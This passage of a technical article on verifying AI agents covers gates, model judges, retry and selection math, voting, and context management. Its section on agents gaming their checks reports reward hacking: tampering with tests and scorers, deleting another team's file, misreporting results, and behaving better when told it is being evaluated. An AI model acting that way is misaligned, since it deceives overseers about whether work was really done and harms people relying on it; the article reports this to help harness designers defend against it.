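        return reply.text
    rejections += 1
    if rejections > MAX_REJECTIONS:
        return hand_to_person(problems)
    messages.append(describe(problems))
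    continue
```

The model can no longer end the run by reporting success. If the harness only added the failed checks to the conversation as advice, the model could still end the run despite them.

The limit on rejections saves budget and also makes bad work less likely to pass the check. Suppose a check wrongly accepts 10% of bad work, and an agent that can't do the task keeps submitting new bad attempts. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 27% after three submissions and 65% after ten. An agent that stops after two or three rejections and hands over the list of problems is more useful than one that keeps trying until something passes.

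A final gate is mainly useful for catching work that the agent left undone. It doesn't replace the checks before each call, because it finds the wrong refund only after the money has gone, and the first query can't show whether order A was still pending when the agent cancelled it.

A developer can write some of the queries once, such as a check that the refund goes to the card on the order, because that rule holds for most returns. Other queries depend on what a particular customer wants, such as cancelling order A, and a model has to extract that goal from the request. If the model misreads the request, the gate will check for the wrong goal. The harness can reduce this risk by asking the customer to confirm a list of goals before the agent starts.

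Many tasks have no database to query, but code can often measure part of the result. The file count that Smyth and colleagues used would work as a gate. The harness knows which files the user asked about and which ones the agent opened, so it can reject a review that skipped some. To classify the reports in their study, Smyth and colleagues gave a judge the agent's report and a code-generated list of unopened files, without the transcript, so the judge only had to decide whether the report admitted that the agent had skipped files.

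This division of labour suits most agents. A gate takes almost no compute and returns the same result every time, but it tests only the conditions someone wrote down. A judge can assess whether a closing message is misleading or an explanation makes sense, but it needs a model call, and the agent's wording can influence its verdict. Training a model against a judge makes this worse. Yang and colleagues cite the simulator in Qwen-AgentWorld, which learned to add assurances of success to its predicted tool outputs. The judge's scores rose, but the predictions became no more accurate.

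### A small test of gates and judges

Afoud and Wu tested part of their design in a pilot with 47 runs. The agents had to answer five questions from MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several linked facts. These five required four facts each. For each question, the agents could search a collection of mostly irrelevant paragraphs. Every model call used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

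The verified versions differed from the plain ReAct loop in two ways. *Gates* checked each answer, for example to confirm that it was not empty, was of the right type (a person for a "who" question) and did not come from a tool error. *Guards* controlled the loop without judging correctness. For example, one guard returned the stored result and a warning when the agent repeated a search.

| Version | Runs | Correct | Gave no answer | Hit the provider's token limit |
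|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct loop | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| With planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| With guards and gates | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| With guards, gates and planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| With guards, gates, planner and judges | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Neither unverified version answered any questions. Half of their runs reached the 12-step cap, and when Afoud and Wu removed the cap, the agents called the same tool until the provider cut them off. The version with guards and gates but no planner answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two. The ten runs were two passes over five questions, and the second pass reproduced the first exactly, so the eight correct runs represent four of the five questions.

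Afoud and Wu acknowledge that they can't attribute this difference to the gates. The unverified agents failed by repeating the same call, so the guard against repeated calls might have been enough by itself. No version gave a confidently wrong answer, so the pilot doesn't test whether gates prevent false success. In informal runs with larger models, unverified agents gave fluent wrong answers, and some of these passed every gate before a judge rejected them.

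In the verified versions, the gates made most of the corrections. They rejected 24 outputs, and in eight cases the agent then produced a different answer that passed. The judges rejected three outputs and corrected one, which had a placeholder where the answer should have been. Afoud and Wu could afterwards catch that error with three lines of code. They recommend running a judge during development, writing a gate for each error it catches repeatedly, and keeping judges at run time for questions of meaning.

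Adding a planner made the verified design worse. Across the three verified versions, one of the 12 runs that carried out a plan was correct, compared with 12 of the 15 runs without one. The plan judge rejected all five plans it saw, usually because a plan didn't guarantee that two things were the same, which no plan can do before the search. The agent then worked without a plan and answered four of those five questions.

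Plans hurt performance partly because they split the 12 steps among four subtasks, leaving three steps for each. A wrong answer to one subtask also spoiled the next. One question asked for the son of the navigator who explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The agent correctly found that Esparza was born in Guadalajara, Mexico. The plan's next step asked for a navigator linked to that region, and the agent returned Giovanni Battista Caviglia. It then moved on to James Cook and never reached an answer. Each result passed its gate because it was a name of the right type from a retrieved paragraph. The pilot had no check that compared the result of one step with what the next step assumed.

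## Making several attempts and choosing between them

When a verifier rejects an agent's work, the harness can hand the task to a person or let the agent try again. It can also run several attempts in parallel and keep one. The extra attempts cost money, and the benefit depends mostly on how good the verifier is.

### What retrying yields

Suppose an attempt is correct with probability *p*, and the verifier rejects correct work with probability *b* and accepts wrong work with probability *a*. One attempt then produces accepted, correct work with probability *p*(1 − *b*), accepted but wrong work with probability (1 − *p*)*a*, and a rejection with probability

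*r* = *pb* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*).

After a rejection the harness starts afresh, up to *k* attempts in all. Every attempt has the same odds, so it doesn't matter which one the verifier finally accepts. Accepted work is correct with probability

*p*(1 − *b*) / (*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*),

whatever *k* is. Allowing more attempts only raises the chance that the verifier accepts something, which is 1 − *r<sup>k</sup>*.

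Take an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, and a verifier that rejects 10% of correct work and accepts 20% of wrong work:

| Attempts allowed | Correct work accepted | Wrong work accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% | 38% |
| 2 | 75% | 11% | 14% |
| 3 | 82% | 12% | 5% |
| 10 | 87% | 13% | 0% |

In every row, 87% of the accepted work is correct. With up to three attempts, the agent delivers correct work 82% of the time and uses 1.5 attempts on average. If the verifier accepts 80% of wrong work instead of 20%, only 63% of the accepted work is correct, and the agent delivers correct work 63% of the time, compared with 60% for one attempt and no verifier.

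A verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that the work is correct by (1 − *b*)/*a*, where *a* is the share of wrong work it accepts and *b* is the share of correct work it rejects. This factor is 4.5 for the better verifier and 1.1 for the worse one. The agent that is correct 60% of the time would need a factor of 66 for 99% of its accepted work to be correct. A verifier that rejects 10% of correct work would reach that factor only if it accepted no more than about 1.4% of wrong work.

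### When attempts fail together

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that every task is equally hard. If the agent instead succeeds 95% of the time on half of its tasks and 25% on the other half, it still averages 60%. But with the better verifier and three attempts, it delivers correct work 72% of the time instead of 82%.

Accepted work is less likely to be correct the more attempts it took, because nearly all the tasks that reach a third attempt are hard. Work that the verifier accepts on the first attempt is correct 87% of the time, compared with 73% on the second and 64% on the third. A pass after several rejections therefore deserves a closer look than an immediate pass. The verifier can also repeat an error, because it gives the same verdict every time an agent submits the same wrong work.

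Retrying also requires an environment that the harness can reset. A coding agent can start again in a fresh container, but the shop can't undo a refund. The shop could run the attempts on a copy of its database and carry out only the calls from the accepted one. The harness should usually clear the conversation too, since agents that notice an error often keep the mistaken belief that caused it. It can still pass on the verifier's reason for the rejection, which may help the next attempt succeed.

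### Choosing among parallel attempts

In best-of-several selection, the harness runs several attempts at a task and a verifier picks one. The success rate can be no higher than the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how close a model judge can get to that limit. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much older model, chose among them.

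The judge reads two trajectories at a time and rates each on a 20-point scale. An ordinary judge returns only its most likely rating. Kwok and colleagues instead read the probability that the model gives to each rating and compute the average:

*R* = Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *P*(rating *g*) × *g*.

If the judge gives the first attempt a 60% chance of a 15 and a 40% chance of a 16, that attempt scores 15.4. A second attempt with a 90% chance of a 15 and a 10% chance of a 16 scores 15.1. An ordinary judge would score both 15, a tie. The harness also averages *R* over eight repetitions and three criteria: whether the work meets the specification, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs show signs of failure.

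One task asked for a faster version of a slow database query with exactly the same output. Two attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 produced a faster query and reported that their own comparison had passed. The correct attempt waited five minutes for the original query to finish on the real database. The failed one gave up on that and ran the original query on a copy with added indexes, which can change the order of tied rows. Over 100 repetitions, an ordinary judge with a 5-point scale preferred the correct attempt 12 times and scored the two equally 88 times, so breaking ties at random would pick the correct attempt about 56 times. Choosing by the averaged 20-point rating picked it 77 times.

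The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of attempts. To make fewer comparisons, Kwok and colleagues first arrange the attempts in a random ring and compare neighbours. Each attempt appears once in the first position and once in the second, which cancels any preference the judge has for a position. They then compare the best few with all the others. In a test with 20 attempts per task, the average attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. The attempt selected this way succeeded 67.1% of the time after 9,630 comparisons, and the one selected by comparing every pair succeeded 67.4% of the time after 13,111.

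Choosing among five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised the Terminal-Bench score from 83.1% to 86.5%, or three more of the 89 tasks. At least one attempt succeeded on 92.1% of the tasks, so a perfect judge would have gained eight. On SWE-bench Verified, the harness chose among three attempts, each from a different model, and solved 78.2% of the tasks, only 1.4 points more than the best of those models solved alone. On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks with simulated medical records, selection raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 70.2% to 73.3%.

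Kwok and colleagues also tested two other Terminal-Bench harnesses. In Terminus-Kira, selection among attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.4%, compared with the model's official single-attempt score of 74.7%. In Terminus-2, selection among attempts by GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.2%, but the comparison figures come from single attempts by other models, so they don't show how much selection added.

The same judge can choose between proposed actions at every step. This needs no reset because the harness runs only the chosen action. With nine proposals per step instead of one, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 48.7% to 55.7% on τ-bench, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench. The shop could use this method for a refund.

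### Why judges rank better than they accept

These gains are compatible with Advani's finding that model judges barely detect false success, because choosing between attempts only requires ranking attempts at the same task. Accepting or rejecting work requires a pass mark that holds across tasks. Suppose a judge scores the right and wrong attempts at one task 12 and 10, and the right and wrong attempts at another task 18 and 16. It ranks both pairs correctly, but any pass mark low enough to accept the right attempt at the first task also accepts the wrong attempt at the second.

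Comparing attempts at the same task cancels out anything that affects both ratings equally, such as the task's difficulty or a confident closing message. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the correct attempt above the failed one in up to 78% of pairs from the same Terminal-Bench task. The equivalent figure for Advani's best judge was 64%, for pairs drawn from different customer-service tasks. Terminal logs probably also contain more evidence of failure than customer-service conversations, so the difference between ranking attempts and deciding whether to accept a single one may explain only part of the gap.

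A ranking error also does less harm. When a pool contains one right and one wrong attempt, a random choice is right half the time, so a judge that is right 78% of the time is a clear improvement. But the judge always picks an attempt, even when all of them have failed, as all five did on seven of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. A harness therefore needs a gate after selection to determine when to hand the task to a person.

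### Testing what the attempts say

A judge that only reads the attempts can't detect an error that they all share. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such errors are. Claude Opus 4.8 made ten attempts at each of 434 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, law and consulting. Zhang and colleagues then examined 1,692 individual claims that the answers should contain, such as a revenue figure.

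All ten attempts agreed on 917 claims, and 34% of those shared answers were wrong, so all ten gave the same wrong answer on about 18% of all the claims. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of getting a claim wrong, all ten would be wrong on only about one claim in 1,000. On the 775 disputed claims, at least one attempt was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time.

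VeriHarness uses the model that made the attempts to check them, but gives it access to the source files and lets it run code. In the paper's worked example, the task is to find a company's 2025 revenue. Two attempts give 100 million dollars and a third gives 120 million.

1. A *disagreement resolver* looks for evidence that separates the competing answers. It finds that the first two used a draft report and that the final report gives 120 million.
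2. In a separate conversation, a *consensus challenger* looks for errors that all the attempts share. It finds that the source figures are in euros.
3. A third model call, which sees both sets of findings but neither conversation, chooses the attempt to build on and writes a list of corrections.
4. The same call applies the corrections, so the delivered report says 120 million euros.

The checkers also have a library of skills, which are short instructions on how particular kinds of document tend to go wrong. Zhang and colleagues compared VeriHarness with other ways of using the same ten attempts on five benchmarks of office and coding work. The table shows the average score:

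| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| One judge call over all ten | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | 49.5 | 51.2 |
| Judge with access to files and code | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, selection only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness with corrections | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best attempt for each task | 62.7 | 63.1 |

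Methods that only read the attempts gained between 0.1 and 2.3 points. Giving the judge the files and tools without the rest of the harness gained about as much as the best of these methods, so access to evidence alone wasn't enough. Selection with the full protocol gained a little over four points, less than a third of what a perfect selector would have gained. Corrections added about two more points, and they can fix errors that every attempt contains.

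Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the full harness:

| Version | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement resolver only | 51.5 | 54.3 |
| Consensus challenger only | 50.0 | 52.6 |
| Both, without the skill library | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| Both, in one conversation | 52.6 | 55.3 |
| Full harness | 53.4 | 56.1 |

The resolver contributes more than the challenger, and running the two in separate conversations helps only a little. The skill library accounts for about a third of the total gain. People wrote it, so some of the improvement comes from human knowledge of how spreadsheets and reports go wrong. Libraries that the model wrote from graded failures did better than the human-written one on the two benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues tried them.

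Selection gained 6.1 points on the APEX-Agents tasks where the ten attempts disagreed, and 0.6 points where they agreed. The challenger never overturned a correct claim that all the attempts shared, but it did not correct many shared errors. In about 70% of those cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the error was in a later step.

Selection cost $1.44 per task with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3.92 with Opus 4.8, and the corrections cost about three times as much as selection. These figures exclude the cost of the attempts. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each, so ten attempts cost about $40 per task. Paying ten times as much for generation to gain about six points makes sense for a legal memo but probably not for a routine customer request.

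### Voting on very small steps

Majority voting did little for whole reports, but it can work extremely well on tiny steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The paper's system, MAKER, made every move correctly with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

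MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which go into the next call's prompt. The prompt omits the earlier history, so the context never grows.

For every move, the harness samples answers until one of them has *k* more votes than any other. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the vote picks the right answer with probability

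1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*<sup>k</sup>*).

Raising the chance of getting one step right to the power *s* gives the chance of getting all *s* steps right. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, an agent that takes a single answer per move would almost certainly make an error within a few thousand moves. Requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of finishing all 1,048,575 moves without an error, and a lead of three, which MAKER used, gives 99.9%.

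The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost grows as *s* ln *s*. The number of moves per call matters much more. If each call had to produce *m* moves, two samples would match only if all *m* moves did, and the expected cost would grow roughly as 1/*p<sup>m</sup>*. At the same error rate, the task would cost about 15,000 times as much with 10,000 moves per call as with one.

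MAKER also discards any answer that is too long or badly formatted and samples again. The model's error rate was around 1 in 1,000 on short answers but rose to around 10% beyond about 700 tokens. Long answers were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps where several samples were wrong together. Repairing badly formatted answers instead left far more moves where the first two votes were both wrong than independent errors would produce. Constrained decoding would remove bad formatting as a warning sign, since it forces the model to write a well-formed answer even when its reasoning has gone wrong.

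The puzzle suits voting because it has a known procedure, which Meyerson and colleagues put in the prompt. Each call needs only that procedure and the current position, and each move has one right answer, so the harness can count votes by exact match. They acknowledge that a short program would also solve the puzzle, but they chose it to test whether models can carry out a plan over many steps, separately from whether they can devise one.

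In most work, deciding the next step is a large part of the job. Two good paragraphs of a legal memo rarely match word for word, and the relevant facts may be spread over many files. Voting also needs the right answer to be more common than any wrong one. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and a single wrong answer 60%, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of choosing the right one to 23%. In the shop, the wrong card had appeared twice in the conversation before the agent looked up order B. If those mentions made the model favour the wrong card, most of the votes would go to it.

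### Exact checkers

If a verifier never accepts wrong work (*a* = 0), everything it accepts is correct, however unreliable the agent is. If the agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and the verifier also accepts every correct solution, 500 independent attempts give a 99% chance of a solution, and nobody has to read the failed attempts.

Proof checkers come closest to this. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or a model can write a proof as code. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions the announcement that month of a Lean proof obtained with Claude. Readers can trust such a proof without knowing how many attempts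 failed before it.

The kernel checks the proof against a formal statement, so people still have to confirm that the statement expresses the intended theorem. Lean also allows `sorry` in place of a missing proof, with only a warning, and lets users add axioms. A harness that treats every file that compiles as a proof would accept both, so harnesses should list the axioms each proof depends on and reject any unexpected ones.

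A test suite gives exact results only for the cases it covers. A program can pass every test and still fail on another input, so *a* is above zero. Tests can also reject correct work, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found. Tests that the agent writes are weaker still, because they can contain the same misunderstanding as the code. In the database example, the failed attempt had passed its own comparison.

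### Agents that game their checks

Repeated attempts select for whatever passes the check, including work that passes without solving the task. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. An agent might edit the tests or write a program that does nothing but return the expected answers for the test inputs.

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan measures this on ordinary tasks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the cheating test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The test counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing boundaries. One agent that had to free space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another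 team was still using.

The tracker's front page gives the rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and two Gemini 4 models. The other rates below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results. The last two columns are calculations for a task that the agent can't solve, with a check that every cheat passes:

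| Model | Runs with cheating | At least one cheat in 3 attempts | At least one cheat in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 2% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 12% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 22% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 46% | 87% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 88% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 95% | over 99% |

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the average rate applies to the task. It overstates the risk if an agent cheats in only a few kinds of scenario, and understates it if agents cheat more when they are stuck. Cheating also matters on hard tasks that the agent can sometimes solve. If an agent solves a task honestly in 10% of its attempts and cheats in 4.1%, then 29% of the attempts that pass are cheats, even if the check never accepts an honest mistake.

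Measured rates depend heavily on the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, on a benchmark of environments with deliberate loopholes, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Both models had a rate of 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. In one environment, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these quick experiments tentative. In some of the runs, Fable 5.2 also misreported the numbers in its own code, so its solutions looked honest at first.

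Past attempts can also spread cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see other agents' work. Of those who then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat offered limited protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. On a new problem with no shared record, 70% of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record.

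A harness that shows the agent its rejected attempts before each new one could have the same effect, although Vaid's agents saw teammates' work and not their own. Reporting which requirement failed, without the rejected code, is safer. The agent should have no write access to the tests, and the final verdict should come from tests not shown during any attempt. If the harness reports the results of those tests after every attempt, the agent can adapt later attempts to them too.

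Both people and model judges can miss a cheat, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in Terminal-Bench tasks in a way that lets code detect when an agent uses one. A harness could do the same and discard every attempt that uses a planted loophole. But an agent that recognises a planted loophole may leave it alone and exploit a real weakness instead. Fable 5.2 avoided most of the deliberate loopholes in peralice's tests, yet on an ordinary Terminal-Bench task with a flawed grader, it moved work outside the part of the program that the grader measured.

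## Dividing the task among separate model calls

Even when a harness retries a task or votes among several attempts, each attempt is still one long conversation that the model rereads in full before every action. The harness can instead divide the task into parts and give each part its own model call or short loop, which starts with only the information it needs. This makes long tasks cheaper and can make them more accurate, if the right information passes from one part to the next.

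### How the transcript grows

The bare loop resends the whole transcript on every turn, so if each turn adds *a* tokens, the model reads *a* tokens on the first turn, 2*a* on the second and *na* on the last of *n* turns. The total is

*a* + 2*a* + … + *na* = *a* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the number of turns. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens a turn for 50 turns ends with a context of 100,000 tokens, but by then it has read 2.55 million. Real runs reach larger totals. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next averages 154 turns and 8 million tokens per problem on SWE-rebench, a set of software issues. The formula gives that total at about 670 new tokens a turn.

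Prompt caching removes most of the cost. The provider stores its computation for a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. *Silent and Costly* (2026) reports that cached input costs roughly a tenth of the standard price. In the 50-turn example, the model reads 100,000 new tokens and rereads 2.45 million, so the input costs as much as 345,000 uncached tokens, or about a seventh of the full price. Kumar (2026), in *TurnCost*, simulated a near-perfect cache on 600 published coding runs and found nearly the same ratio. The cache served 98.6% of the input, and ignoring it overstated the cost by a factor of 7.1. At 75% cache efficiency, the factor fell to 2.4.

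The cost still grows faster than the number of turns. Going from 50 to 100 turns multiplies the cached input cost in the example by about 3.4. Across Kumar's runs, the number of turns alone accounted for 84% of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale), and the average size of a tool's output accounted for 4%. Some of the relationship between turns and cost is automatic, because the cost is a sum over turns. Kumar didn't test whether agents could do the same work in fewer turns.

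Caching works only while the beginning of the prompt stays the same, so a timestamp at the top of the instructions prevents reuse. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, measured savings of 41% to 80% in web research sessions with 10,000-token instructions. Caching only the instructions saved about as much as caching everything.

Shortening the transcript also changes the beginning of the prompt, which prevents cache reuse, so estimates that ignore caching overstate the savings. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) compares resending everything with holding the context to 4,000 tokens, in a run where each turn adds 500. Resending uses about 6 times as many tokens over 100 turns and 13 times as many over 200. But if cached reads cost a tenth of the full price and the harness rewrites the short context every turn, leaving nothing to reuse, the full transcript is cheaper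 over 100 turns. It costs the equivalent of about 300,000 full-price tokens, against 400,000 for the short context. Over 200 turns it is more expensive, at 1.1 million against 800,000.

### What a long transcript does to accuracy

Models can also do worse as their context fills up, an effect that engineers call *context rot*. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini et al., 2026) tested three models on up to 40 coding issues in a row without clearing the conversation, and compared the results with fresh sessions on the same issues. With a 200,000-token window, the harness summarised the conversation when the window was nearly full. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed within a point of their fresh-session scores, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost five to six points. With a million-token window, the harness could keep up to 900,000 tokens of raw history, and all three models did worse. GPT-5.4 lost 4.3 points,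 Opus 4.6 7.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro 15.1.

On personal-assistant tasks, a very small window of 32,000 tokens forced frequent summaries and also cut accuracy by 2 to 12 points, even in fresh sessions. The three models tested are no longer among the most capable, and the study used sequences of separate tasks, where most of the old material was irrelevant to the current task.

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents searching for answers to difficult questions in single long tasks. As transcripts grew, the models increasingly gave up, or gave wrong answers that they had marked as uncertain in their reasoning, long before the context window was full. On the BrowseComp question set, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs ended in one of these ways. Prompting the model to keep searching, up to twice per run, lowered this share only to 57.8%.

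Hard questions produce long transcripts, so length could reflect difficulty. Xia and colleagues partly addressed this by also scoring how many steps in each run made no progress. Among runs of similar length, those with more failed steps ended badly more often, and among runs with a similar share of failed steps, the longer ones usually did too.

Long transcripts don't stop agents from repeating themselves. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a benchmark in which coding agents reread files and repeated failed calls more often as the conversation grew. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) counted a run as looping if the agent repeated a tool call and got the same result. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of its runs on CodeGym, a set of tool-use tasks, even with its full history in view.

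Mittal (2026) argues in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that agents fail more on longer tasks because they take more steps, not because the context grows. Nine models worked through synthetic tasks, such as tracking account balances, of up to 32 operations. Shortening the history made success fall faster as tasks got longer. However, 32 short operations produce little clutter to remove, and many of the models were small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The result is better evidence that cutting the history can remove something the agent needs than that long contexts are harmless.

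### Fresh contexts and what passes between them

If the harness divides the 50-step task into five subtasks of ten steps and starts each one in a new context with a 1,000-token brief, the model reads 120,000 tokens per subtask, or 600,000 in total instead of 2.55 million. With caching, the total falls from the equivalent of 345,000 uncached tokens to about 155,000. This smaller saving shrinks further if the model has to look things up again in later subtasks.

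A new context contains neither the old mistakes nor the old facts, so the harness has to pass on what the next part needs. The most reliable way is to have code keep a record of accepted results outside the conversation. In the shop, the record could hold "order A: cancelled" and "order B: paid with card_71", and the harness would add each line only after a database query had confirmed it. The next model call would read these lines but not the order histories behind them.

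Agents can also keep their own notes and scripts in files, but errors in those files persist too. One agent in Froger and colleagues' tests wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, and the script was reused in later tasks. Runs using scripts with a fixed limit like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched every record. The comparison is observational, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

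Summaries are easy to add but lose information that nobody can identify in advance. When the harness summarised Qwen3-8B's history at 4,096 tokens, the share of looping runs rose from 29.0% to 57.3%. To find out why, Chen and colleagues took 300 points in these runs and sampled the agent's next action with and without the record of its latest call. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. In the shop, an agent that lost the record of the return could issue a second refund.

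This small model still looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs when the summary kept a list of past calls. Code can block a repeated call by comparing each proposed call with the stored list, but the model may keep proposing it.

According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, a harness that summarises only when the context window is nearly full leaves the model working with stale material for many steps, while one that summarises at fixed intervals may do so in the middle of a subtask.

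A system can lose less information by writing a short digest of each past attempt and keeping the full record where the agent can retrieve it. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) tested this on agents that repeatedly try to improve a solution. The digests covered an average of 42.0 past attempts in about 12,100 tokens, while a design that kept recent attempts in full covered 6.2 attempts in about 18,400 tokens. A third design merged all older attempts into one summary of limited length. It used little context but didn't sustain improvement.

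Deleting old tool outputs can also work. *MatClaw* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment on SWE-bench in which replacing them with placeholders halved the cost, and the agent solved as many tasks as it did with model-written summaries.

A *subagent* is a separate agent that the main agent starts for one subtask. It works in its own context and returns only its result, so its dead ends never enter the main transcript. Xia and colleagues compared this with other remedies, allowing at most 100 turns per run. The table shows average accuracy on three question sets and the average number of tool calls on BrowseComp:

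| Method | Qwen3.5-397B accuracy | Tool calls | GLM-4.7 accuracy | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct loop | 54.4% | 21.7 | 51.8% | 27.7 |
| Summary at a length limit | 59.3% | 57.7 | 60.4% | 62.8 |
| Older tool outputs deleted | 60.1% | 40.5 | 59.9% | 50.3 |
| Deletion and summaries | 62.9% | 46.8 | 60.2% | 50.1 |
| Subagents | 64.9% | 57.4 | 57.5% | 65.8 |

Every remedy beat the plain loop, but agents using the remedies also searched about twice as much or more on BrowseComp. Xia and colleagues conclude that a shorter context helps mainly because the model keeps looking instead of giving up. On question sets where giving up was less common, running the plain loop several times and discarding the runs that gave up matched or beat the remedies with the same number of tool calls. Subagents were the best remedy for Qwen3.5 and the worst for GLM-4.7, perhaps because the main agent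 has to decide what to delegate and how to describe it.

A vague brief can reintroduce the errors that a fresh context was meant to avoid. If the shop's main agent asks a subagent to "refund the jacket to the customer's card", the subagent has two cards to choose from and cannot see the customer's instruction.

The subagent can also receive the old history as data to search instead of text to read. Li, Liu and colleagues (*Harness as a Language*, 2026) built an agent that writes Python. When its context fills up, it starts a subagent with a summary, the next steps and a variable containing the complete history. They tested it on StuLife, a simulated academic year of 1,284 tasks, 207 of which depend on a detail from more than 50 tasks earlier. With GPT-5.4 nano, the agent solved 73% of those 207. A version that could start subagents but couldn't access the history and the original prompt as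 variables solved 39%, and a specialised memory system solved 62% to 67% at three to five times the cost. These results come from one benchmark and one small model, but they show how much a summary alone can lose when tasks depend on old details.

### Letting code decide the order

In all of these designs, a model still chooses what happens next. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that this is why the transcript has to grow, since the model must reread the history to work out where it is in the task. If ordinary code controls the order of the steps, a variable can store the current step, and each model call needs only the input for its own step.

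The simplest version is a *pipeline*, a fixed sequence of steps. A *state machine* adds branches and loops, and conditions in the code determine the next step. A *dependency graph* records which steps need the results of which others, so independent steps can run at the same time. An engineer writes the structure once for a class of requests, whereas the planners described in earlier sections write a new plan for each request.

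Agentless, which researchers at the University of Illinois published in 2024, argued for pipelines in software engineering. Its harness first had a model narrow down the location of a bug from files to functions to lines. The model then wrote several candidate patches, and the harness ran tests and picked one by vote. The model never chose which tool to use or what to do next. With GPT-4o, Agentless fixed 32% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, more than the open-source agents of the time, at about $0.70 per issue. Fixing a reported bug suits a pipeline because most fixes go through the same stages.

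### The shop request as a state machine

The shop could handle the customer's request from the first section with the following states.

| State | Done by | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read request | model | fill in a form with the order to cancel, the items to return and where the refund should go | Look up, or Ask customer if a field is missing |
| Look up | code | fetch orders A and B | Cancel if order A is pending, otherwise Return |
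| Cancel | code | `cancel_order("A")` | Return |
| Return | code | `return_items("B", ["jacket"], orderB.paid_with)` | Check |
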